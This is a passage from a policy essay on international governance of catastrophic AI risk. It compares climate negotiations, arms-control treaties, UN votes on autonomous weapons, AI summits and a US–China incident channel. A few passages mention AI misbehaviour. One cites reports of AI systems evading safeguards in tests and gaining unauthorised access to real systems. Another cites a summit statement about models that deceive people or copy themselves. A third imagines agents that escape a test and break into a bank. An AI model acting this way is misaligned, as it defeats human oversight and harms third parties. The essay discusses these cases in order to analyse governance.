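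Members have reasonable grounds for not giving tipping points a separate agenda item. Lower emissions reduce the risk of crossing nearly every threshold, and members already negotiate about emissions. Their agenda is also crowded. The Antalya conference opened with more than 100 agenda items and had postponed or deferred 11 of them by the fourth day, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31 draft text update 12 November* (2026). No UN body is negotiating limits on frontier AI, so other negotiations do not reduce catastrophic AI risk in this way.

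### Why members cannot vote

The 1992 climate convention requires members to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. At the first conference, in 1995, oil exporters including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to accept majority voting on substantive matters. A state that benefits from consensus can therefore keep it by objecting to majority voting.

The convention allows members to amend it by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment that would permit voting on other decisions as a last resort. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that members again held this proposal in abeyance when the Antalya conference opened. Even if three quarters of members approved the amendment, it would bind only the states that ratified it, so members could disagree about which decisions were valid.

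Goodfellow, who campaigns for voting, also quotes an account of talks on 12 November about how the convention makes decisions. Tuvalu, supported by Monaco, wanted to examine the options for voting, but the Arab Group replied that consensus was "the only way forward". Chatterjee and Kung report that members did not agree, so the subject moves automatically to the next conference.

The June 2025 climate talks in Bonn, a session of less than two weeks, started more than a day and a half late because members were arguing behind closed doors about the agenda. Bolivia, on behalf of a group that includes China and Saudi Arabia, had proposed two items, one on the finance that rich countries owe poorer ones and one on trade measures. Brazil, which was preparing to host the Belém conference, had warned governments a month earlier not to add contentious items, according to e-mc2.gr's *Bonn Bulletin*.

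Adopting agendas promptly doesn't guarantee progress either. In June 2026 members adopted theirs on the first day, but on many items they could not agree on a document to send to Antalya, according to IISD's *Progress hard to find at 2026 Bonn Climate Change Conference* (2026). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 18 June 2026* (2026) reported that research and systematic observation was among the items still unresolved on the last day. New findings about tipping points would normally come up under that item.

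### The Security Council veto of December 2021

Governments frustrated with the climate convention could also take the subject to the Security Council. The Council first debated climate change in 2007, and in 2011 it agreed on a presidential statement that climate change might aggravate existing threats to peace. In 2017 it recognised the effects of climate change in a resolution on the Lake Chad region.

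In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed the UN Security Council's first general resolution on climate and security. It would have asked the Secretary-General to make climate risks part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. It did not limit emissions or deal specifically with tipping points. More than 110 countries co-sponsored it. On 13 December twelve of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the resolution failed.

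Russia argued that the resolution would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one. India argued that climate change belonged in the climate convention, where every country has a say. India's point about representation is fair, but leaving the subject to the convention would also keep it in a forum where one country can block a decision. Russia has made a similar argument for discussing military AI in bodies that work by consensus.

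The Council kept talking about climate change after the veto. It debated rising seas in February 2023 and the links between climate change and hunger a year later.

### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Even without a veto, governments might do too little about a threshold they cannot locate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this on students in groups of ten. Each player started with €20 and could buy up to 20 chips for a shared pot, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each player 5 cents. If the pot fell short of a threshold, every player suffered a large loss. Players could propose a target and make non-binding pledges beforehand.

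| What was uncertain | Threshold | Loss per player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 chips | €15 | Most groups avoided the loss |
| The damage | 150 chips | €10 to €20 | Most groups avoided the loss |
| The threshold | 100 to 200 chips | €15 | Cooperation collapsed |
| Both | 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | Cooperation collapsed |

When the threshold is known to be 150, the group can reach it if each player buys 15 chips for €6. If one player buys none, the group misses it and that player loses €15 to save €6. Players who trust the others to contribute therefore have a strong reason to contribute too. Uncertainty about the damage changes little, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, exceeds the €6 saved.

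When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, any one chip is unlikely to decide whether the group reaches it. If the pot contains 150 chips, one more lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player (1 percent of €15). With the usual payment of 5 cents, each player gains 20 cents. The ten players together gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the player who buys it gets only 20 cents. So each player does better by buying fewer chips, but if everyone does this, the group is sure to miss the threshold.

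A narrower range makes each chip more valuable to its buyer:

| Possible threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Cost of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | €1 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | €1 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | €1 |

With these payoffs, buying the chip stops being worthwhile once the range is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges on either side of this dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). As they had predicted, cooperation was very sensitive to which side a group was on. Better science might therefore achieve little for years and then make a large difference once the range becomes narrow enough. But Barrett told Climate Central that scientists could never remove enough of the uncertainty.

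Cooperation could be easier for governments than for the students, who were equals playing for small sums over a short time. Governments negotiate for decades and can punish a country that does too little, for example by restricting trade with it. But the experiment's result fits the climate talks well, because governments have agreed on a temperature limit and have not cut emissions enough to stay below it.

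### How far this applies to AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people could no longer control it. A developer that trains a slightly stronger model may add a little to the risk for everyone, but keeps most of the profit. If the experiments are a good guide, more vivid descriptions of the catastrophe would do little to change this. It would help more if researchers could show that no known method can control systems above a particular, measurable level of capability.

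AI differs from the game in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. The United States and China have most of the computing power, and two governments can watch each other more easily than ten players or 198 members of a climate convention can. But the players all knew that a threshold existed, whereas some AI experts doubt that AI has one. The players' contributions also added up, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one. With AI, if one company loses control of a dangerous system, the restraint of all the others may not help.

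The experiments also measure how much people contribute, not which subjects they discuss. Groups facing an uncertain threshold could still propose targets and make pledges. Uncertainty about where the danger begins is therefore a better explanation for weak commitments on AI risk than for its absence from agendas.

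## Majority votes and treaties made outside consensus forums

Climate negotiators have stayed in a convention where they cannot outvote an objector, but governments in other blocked forums have sometimes gone elsewhere. They took a ban on nuclear tests to the UN General Assembly in 1996, negotiated a landmine ban among themselves in 1997, and put a treaty on the arms trade to a vote in 2013. Each treaty has more than 100 members, but neither the United States nor Russia is now a full member of any.

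### How states leave a blocked forum

Supporters of a treaty first have to agree that the forum is deadlocked. This can take years, because the next session could always produce a compromise.

Supporters of a treaty blocked in a consensus forum need another venue. If they already have a finished text, they can ask the General Assembly to adopt it by majority vote. If they don't, the Assembly can start negotiations, or a friendly government can host a conference whose rules allow voting.

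Finally, they have to persuade states to ratify the treaty, which means formally agreeing to be bound by it. The text specifies how many states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. If the text also names particular states that must ratify, each of them can again block the treaty from taking effect.

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) looked at earlier treaties made outside consensus forums for lessons about autonomous weapons. It concluded that four things help states write a strong treaty quickly: a common purpose, decisions by vote, ambitious deadlines and a commitment to inclusivity. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign against these weapons, so it had a stake in the answer.

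### The nuclear test ban, 1996

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a test ban in January 1994. By the summer of 1996 its Dutch chair, Jaap Ramaker, had a compromise text that the five recognised nuclear powers would accept. India rejected it, partly because it contained no timetable for nuclear disarmament. India also objected that the treaty would take effect only after 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, had ratified it. It saw the list as a way of pressing it to join.

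In August India stopped the Conference from adopting the text or sending it to the General Assembly. Australia then submitted the same text directly to the Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

India and the other 43 listed states could no longer block the treaty's adoption, but each could still block its entry into force, because the text still required all 44 to ratify it. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but thirty years later it is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

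The treaty has probably still had some effect. Between 1996 and 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea appear to have exploded nuclear devices. The treaty's members built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. The treaty isn't the only reason tests have been rare, since the older nuclear powers had plenty of data from earlier tests and had mostly stopped testing before they signed.

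### The landmine ban, 1997

In May 1996, CCW members finished revising their protocol on mines, restricting anti-personnel mines but not banning them. Armies could still use detectable ones, but any laid outside fenced and marked areas had to self-destruct after a time. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the United States all wanted to keep at least some of these weapons, so no single government had to veto a ban.

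That October Canada hosted a meeting of governments that wanted to go further. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria wrote a draft, and Norway hosted the negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that endorsed the goal of a ban could take part fully, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

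The United States joined the Oslo talks on a landmine ban late. It asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a long delay before the main duties applied. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals and stayed out of the treaty. It could have blocked the text in the CCW, which works by consensus, but the governments in Oslo could go on without it, and 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa that December. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states and took effect in March 1999.

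Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, then rose again with new wars. Russia, which never joined, has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. Governments that accept a ban their rivals reject may abandon it when they no longer feel safe.

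### The Arms Trade Treaty, 2013

In 2009 the General Assembly agreed to hold a conference on a treaty to regulate sales of conventional weapons. The United States supported this only on the condition that the conference worked by consensus. The first attempt failed in July 2012, when the United States, Russia and other countries asked for more time on the last day. At a second conference, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text on 28 March 2013.

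When the Assembly called the second conference, it asked the president to report back immediately afterwards, so supporters could quickly put the treaty to a vote if consensus failed. Five days after the objections, the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, including those of Russia, China and India.

The treaty took effect in December 2014, after 50 ratifications. China joined in 2020 despite having abstained. The United States signed in 2013, but Donald Trump announced in 2019 that it would not become a member.

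The treaty's effect is hard to assess. Members must refuse a sale if they know the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or war crimes, but each government judges this for itself. Britain and France, both members, kept selling arms to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen.

### The General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons

Since 2023 the General Assembly has voted every year on autonomous weapons. Each resolution goes through the disarmament committee before the full Assembly votes.

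| Year | Committee: for, against, abstained | Full Assembly: for, against, abstained | Main step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Made the subject a formal item for the next session |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Set up talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Asked the CCW to complete elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |
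| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Vote usually follows in December | Asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

Austria led the first resolution, according to Computer Weekly (2023). Stop Killer Robots (2023) considered the new agenda item one of the resolution's most important results, because it gave states another place in the UN to pursue the subject. The coalition's *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reported that the New York talks would include all states for the first time. About a third of the UN's members do not belong to the CCW and so cannot make decisions there.

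Vote totals change between the committee and the General Assembly partly because small delegations miss votes. In 2024, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their support in the Assembly vote, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

In 2025 and 2026 the majority voted to ask the CCW to act, although the United States and Russia could block any decision there. The majority could have opened negotiations in the Assembly instead. Some governments probably preferred the CCW because they wanted the main military powers to take part. Others may have supported a request to negotiate "an instrument" because an instrument need not be binding.

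The vote on 29 October 2026 overstates support for a separate treaty. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey did not vote against the resolution, but they also resisted binding rules in Geneva three weeks later, according to EU diplomats cited in Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The roughly 100 states that favoured a binding instrument in Geneva are a better guide to who might join one.

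In November, CCW members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, and no government appears to have announced a plan to negotiate outside the CCW since. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now look elsewhere. Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials wanted states to be ready for a new process. But Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, expected supporters to wait. In Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, he said that a separate process would depend on the results of the 2027 and 2028 talks and on whether the majority was willing to act.

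Rauf called such a process an "Oslo Process", after the talks Norway started in 2007, when CCW members had failed to agree on negotiations. Those talks produced a ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW. The weak mandate of November 2026 makes a similar decision harder, because a government that wants to stay in the CCW can say it is still working on the issue.

### A treaty without a leading AI state

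Supporters moved the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty out of consensus forums quickly because the texts were finished. Governments have no such text on catastrophic AI risk, so they would have to begin with a conference of willing states, as Canada did for the landmine ban, or with a negotiating mandate from the General Assembly, as supporters of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty did.

They would also have to decide whether a treaty was worth having without the United States or China. A landmine ban helps even if producers such as Russia stay out, because members that lay fewer mines make their own people and neighbours safer. But an AI catastrophe could begin in one country and harm every other, including those that had followed the rules.

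A partial agreement could still reduce the danger. Suppose three countries develop frontier AI, and the yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 5 percent for country A, 3 percent for B and 1 percent for C. If the chances are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99), or about 8.8 percent a year. If B and C join a treaty that removes their share of the risk while A stays out, the combined risk falls to 5 percent a year.

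| Situation | Risk each year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 8.8% | 60% |
| B and C join, and A changes nothing | 5% | 40% |
| B and C join, but A takes over much of their work | 8% | 57% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two separate problems. Even in the middle row, the treaty prevents only a third of the ten-year risk. In the last row, it achieves very little because developers and customers have moved to the country without rules. A treaty could also have the opposite effect. If A was hurrying mainly because it feared B, slowing B down might let A take more care.

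A treaty that only some countries join would do less to prevent misuse. If one country allows a company to publish a model that can help novices make a biological weapon, people in every other country can download it. The safeguards that companies in those countries put on their own models would then do little good.

### What outsiders can still do

A treaty can influence governments that never join it. The Mine Ban Treaty influenced the United States, but how much depended on who was president and whether there was a war. The United States has paid for more mine clearance than any other country, and in 2014 it promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside Korea. Donald Trump dropped that promise in 2020, Joe Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden approved sending such mines to Ukraine.

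Norms also work better when others can see violations. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, and landmines injure people. A company that skipped a safety test before using a model internally would leave no such evidence, so an AI treaty would need reporting rules or whistleblower protections before it could embarrass anyone who hadn't joined it.

Outsiders may have more leverage through markets and supply chains. They could set conditions for selling AI services and restrict the equipment that developers need. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. If these suppliers sold only to developers that passed agreed tests, the restriction would affect even countries outside the treaty.

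Both places, however, depend on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The Netherlands has restricted sales to China, largely under American pressure. So far this leverage has mostly served the United States, a leading AI state, and would be much harder to use against that country.

The General Assembly can also vote for steps that need no cooperation from the leading states. In December 2024, it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, including whether an international agency for biological safety and security would be feasible, according to a United Nations press release. That resolution passed without a vote. Supporters of action on catastrophic AI risk could ask for a similar study of how states might detect and respond to a loss of control, and put the subject on the next session's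 agenda.

A majority would not be guaranteed, and would depend heavily on the resolution's sponsor and wording. In November 2025 the disarmament committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, Klare reported. A year later the Russian draft on civilian AI governance that EconoTimes covered won only 58 percent of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. That is enough for an ordinary resolution but short of the two thirds needed for an "important question", such as a recommendation on peace and security.

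A study or an agenda item could leave states better prepared if a leading government later changed its mind, because officials would already have worked out definitions and possible rules. It would not make any model safer by itself, and majority votes may not lead to negotiations. After three years of resolutions on autonomous weapons, the majority was still asking the CCW to negotiate.

### The danger of splitting the law

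Critics of leaving a consensus forum argue that it splits the law into strict rules for the states that need them least and weak rules, or none, for the major powers. Governments that care most about a subject may also put their diplomats and money into the new treaty and neglect the old forum.

The landmine case only partly supports this argument. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the 1997 ban, which was negotiated outside the CCW, but all five remain bound by the weaker protocol on mines that they accepted within it.

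In 2008 more than 90 states signed a treaty banning cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China did not. In 2011 the United States supported a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states, most of which had signed the stricter treaty, used the CCW's consensus rule to block the protocol because they feared it would make newer cluster munitions seem acceptable. As a result, the largest military powers still have no treaty limits specifically on these weapons.

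No consensus forum has written a treaty on frontier AI, so a treaty among willing states would divide less existing law. But if its definitions and tests suited only those states, the United States and China might later write their own, and a developer could face two sets of tests that measured different things. States could reduce this risk by starting with technical standards that the leading developers already use and by letting other states join in stages.

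## Summits, coalitions and bilateral deals

A treaty among willing states would probably leave out the United States, China or both, but smaller and less formal venues have sometimes included them. Both countries signed the declaration of the first AI summit in 2023, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

Four questions help in judging such a venue: whether its participants name catastrophic AI risk; whether the United States and China, which have most of the computing power, both take part; whether anyone accepts a duty; and whether anyone checks that they carry it out. Governments may find it easier to sign a frank warning if it doesn't oblige them to do anything, so a venue can do well on the first question because it does badly on the third.

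### Four AI summits

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In a declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and systems that do not follow human intent. They promised to study these risks together, but no government had to change a law or test a model. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed to work together on testing models before release.

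South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement there, but China attended without signing. The statement described severe risks in more detail than governments had at Bletchley, including models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The signatories also agreed that before the following summit they would work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe.

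Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made separate promises in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety plan, to say which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company could set its own limit, and no outsider could penalise it for breaking its promises.

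Governments shifted their focus away from severe risk at the third summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that covered access to the technology, jobs and energy use. The statement mentioned the earlier safety promises but contained no warning of catastrophe, and governments did not produce the thresholds they had promised in Seoul.

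The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, for different reasons. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" and warned against excessive regulation. British officials complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and said too little about national security.

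India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By 21 February, 86 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and two international organisations had endorsed its declaration. The declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through skills, shared resources and economic growth. It included a section on secure and trustworthy AI, but the measures in that section were voluntary, and the declaration did not warn of catastrophic harm.

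| Summit | Signatories of the text | United States and China | What they agreed about severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024, ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU | United States only | Models might help make weapons or evade human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | China only | No warning of catastrophe |
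| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Both | No warning of catastrophe |

### From safety to opportunity

A summit's host chooses its name, invites the guests and writes the first draft of its closing statement. The first AI summit was called the AI Safety Summit, the third the AI Action Summit and the fourth the AI Impact Summit.

Each host also had its own reasons for holding a summit. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted Britain to lead on the safety of frontier AI, and he kept the guest list short. South Korea, which has large chip and electronics companies, added innovation and inclusion to safety as summit themes. Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to advertise France as a place to build AI, and announced €109 billion of mostly private investment. India presented itself as a voice for developing countries, which mostly wanted access to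 the technology.

Donald Trump had also returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. That January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a much lower cost, which encouraged other governments to think they could still compete. As more countries attended, hosts had to make room for more subjects.

Governments probably lost less interest in severe risk than the declarations suggest. Yoshua Bengio's team published full editions of the *International AI Safety Report* just before the Paris and New Delhi summits. National safety institutes kept testing models. Specialists continued much of the work on severe risk while political leaders talked about investment.

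### What the summits imply about the consensus rule

The summits had no formal consensus rule. A government that disliked a declaration could decline to sign it, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris, but could not stop the others from adopting it. A consensus rule therefore cannot explain why severe risk disappeared from the summits' main texts within two years.

The rule's critics could reply that hosts act as if they needed consensus, because a host that wants many signatures has a reason to remove anything an important guest dislikes. This may well have happened in New Delhi, where the United States signed a declaration with no binding measures a year after it had refused to sign in Paris. But it is a weak explanation for the Paris text. France lost the American and British signatures anyway, and could have put a warning about catastrophe into a statement that neither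 country was going to sign. France and many of its guests more likely had other priorities.

The Bletchley summit poses a different problem for the procedural explanation. The United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia all accepted the word "catastrophic" there, so a warning about severe risk can win very broad agreement. Their acceptance is weaker evidence of whether they would have taken on duties, because Britain did not ask them to.

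Four summits are too few to separate the causes, especially since the host, the guest list and the American president all changed between Bletchley and Paris. Still, the evidence from them points more to the issue's low priority and the preferences of leading governments than to the voting rule.

### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories pointed out that AI systems had recently evaded safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They insisted that AI must remain under human control, and they made three requests:

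- Companies should adopt transparent safety plans, with mandatory testing before release. Independent evaluators should have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Countries in every region should have access to expertise and to evaluations they can trust.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when models crossed certain levels of capability.

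These requests are much more specific than anything in the Bletchley declaration. For example, suppose governments agreed that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen had crossed a threshold. If a developer's tests found that ability in a model, the institution would convene states to decide what to do. The signatories did not define any thresholds or propose giving the institution the power to stop the developer.

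Published counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish president's official list of 21 September has 22 names, including Finland's president and prime minister and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The list therefore covers 20 countries and the Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the Commission. Someone may have counted Finland twice, or another country may have joined overnight, since the call remained open.

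The signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany and Spain, as well as G77 members Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, so the call had support beyond rich Western countries. The signatories tried to meet developing countries' main concern by asking for stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI.

But the countries that build most frontier AI were missing. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The 20 countries could regulate their own markets, but they could not require OpenAI to test a model it used only inside the United States.

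In a Norwegian broadcast reported in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), an interviewer asked Torgeir Micaelsen, the minister for digitalisation, what an appeal would change. He admitted that the question was fair, but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the leading research.

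The request for an international institution is the closest a group of governments has come to proposing a mandate on catastrophic AI risk. But it is only a request to explore the idea, and none of the 20 countries appears to have submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly.

### The Paris call on AI safety and security

On 9 November, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) had the support of six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September, but France had not. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral AI.

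The signatories of the new Paris text wanted to reduce both kinds of catastrophic AI risk. The first was dangerous misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second was the risk from growing autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control". In this respect the text is closer to those from Bletchley and Seoul than to the statement from the summit France hosted in Paris 21 months earlier.

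They agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They also promised to publish test results in a standard format, apart from sensitive findings, and to set up a public collection of testing methods. Common tests could let outsiders compare how dangerous different models are, which they cannot do if one company tests a model with 100 questions about viruses and another watches novices attempt laboratory work. However, developers might also train their models to do well on those tests.

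Because companies signed it, the declaration can reach American developers without the US government. But the signatories also agreed that companies should follow standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", under their oversight. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the main authority is the US government, which did not sign. Google, Meta and every Chinese developer were also missing from the list of 9 November.

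The signatories used the word "commit", but the declaration is not a treaty. If a company withheld a test result, the other signatories could criticise it, but a government could act only if its own law allowed it. Still, its promise of independent evaluation makes the declaration one of the few recent texts in which participants accept some outside checking.

### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

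The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again at a summit in May 2026, and their governments planned further talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The proposal left out chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Leaving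 them out avoided the trade that had divided the delegations in Geneva.

The leaders accepted the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The terms in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) are very short. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the main ones:

- The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November.
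- They agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents.

The White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Chinese officials kept "AI" in their version, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Otherwise the two accounts closely agree.

AI was a small part of Xi's visit. Wang (2026) reported in *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* that it was one of eight outcomes on the Chinese list, along with tariff cuts and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The two countries' armed forces separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as lacking major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

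The channel could be useful in an emergency. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered the attack, and a quick warning from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But the channel would not have prevented the escape or given anyone the means to stop the agents.

Neither government has explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

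These gaps matter because a government may not want to send a warning. It would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a system, and it might reveal a weakness that its rival could exploit. Without a definition of which incidents require a warning, officials can always decide that one was not serious enough.

Some commentators have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 the two governments made a more precise commitment, to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI arrangement has no public equivalent of that duty. A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

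On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Regular exchanges could help prevent accidents as well as manage them, but that would depend on what the companies and governments were willing to show a rival.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for cooperation on AI safety the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first referring to "any military decisions" and then saying that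 no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Under the second, narrower version, an army could still let AI choose many smaller targets.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is operating. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

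Despite these gaps, the arrangement includes the two states that most other initiatives lack, and they agreed on it within a week of the American proposal. They agreed so quickly partly because it left out limits, inspections and chips, so the speed is a poor guide to how quickly they could agree on rules that restricted their companies.

### Institutes, the G7, the Council of Europe and the G20

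Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In November 2024, institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco for the first meeting of an international network. The founding members included Kenya but not China. Members have run joint tests, including in several languages, to compare their methods.

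The network later replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", after Britain and the United States dropped the word from their own institutes' names. The technical work can continue under another name, and governments that dislike talk of safety may find the work easier to support. But the network cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Its members usually depend on companies' permission or on national law.

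The G7 started its own process in Hiroshima in 2023, under Japan's presidency. That October it published a voluntary code of conduct under which companies developing advanced AI should look for severe risks, including models that could help with biological weapons or copy themselves. Since 2025 companies have been able to report on their progress through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Companies write these reports themselves. The reports make their practices more visible, but the process doesn't include checking whether the reports are true.

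In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day, though they still had to ratify it. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members must assess the risks that AI poses to all three, and they report to a conference of the parties.

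The Council of Europe's treaty would do little about catastrophic AI risk. It does not cover national defence, and members may exempt activities that protect national security. Each member can also decide whether to apply the treaty's rules directly to companies or deal with them in some other way, so a binding treaty can still leave the most important developers largely to national governments. The American delegation was among those that wanted this flexibility during the negotiations.

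Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September 2026 that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming G20 presidency, Stanciuc reported. But the United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan.

Burnham would normally need every leader's agreement for a joint declaration. However, South Africa issued one at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 even though the United States had boycotted the meeting and objected. Britain could do the same, but the agreement would then exclude the United States, the leading AI state and a British ally, and would probably anger it.

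### Who gets to write the rules

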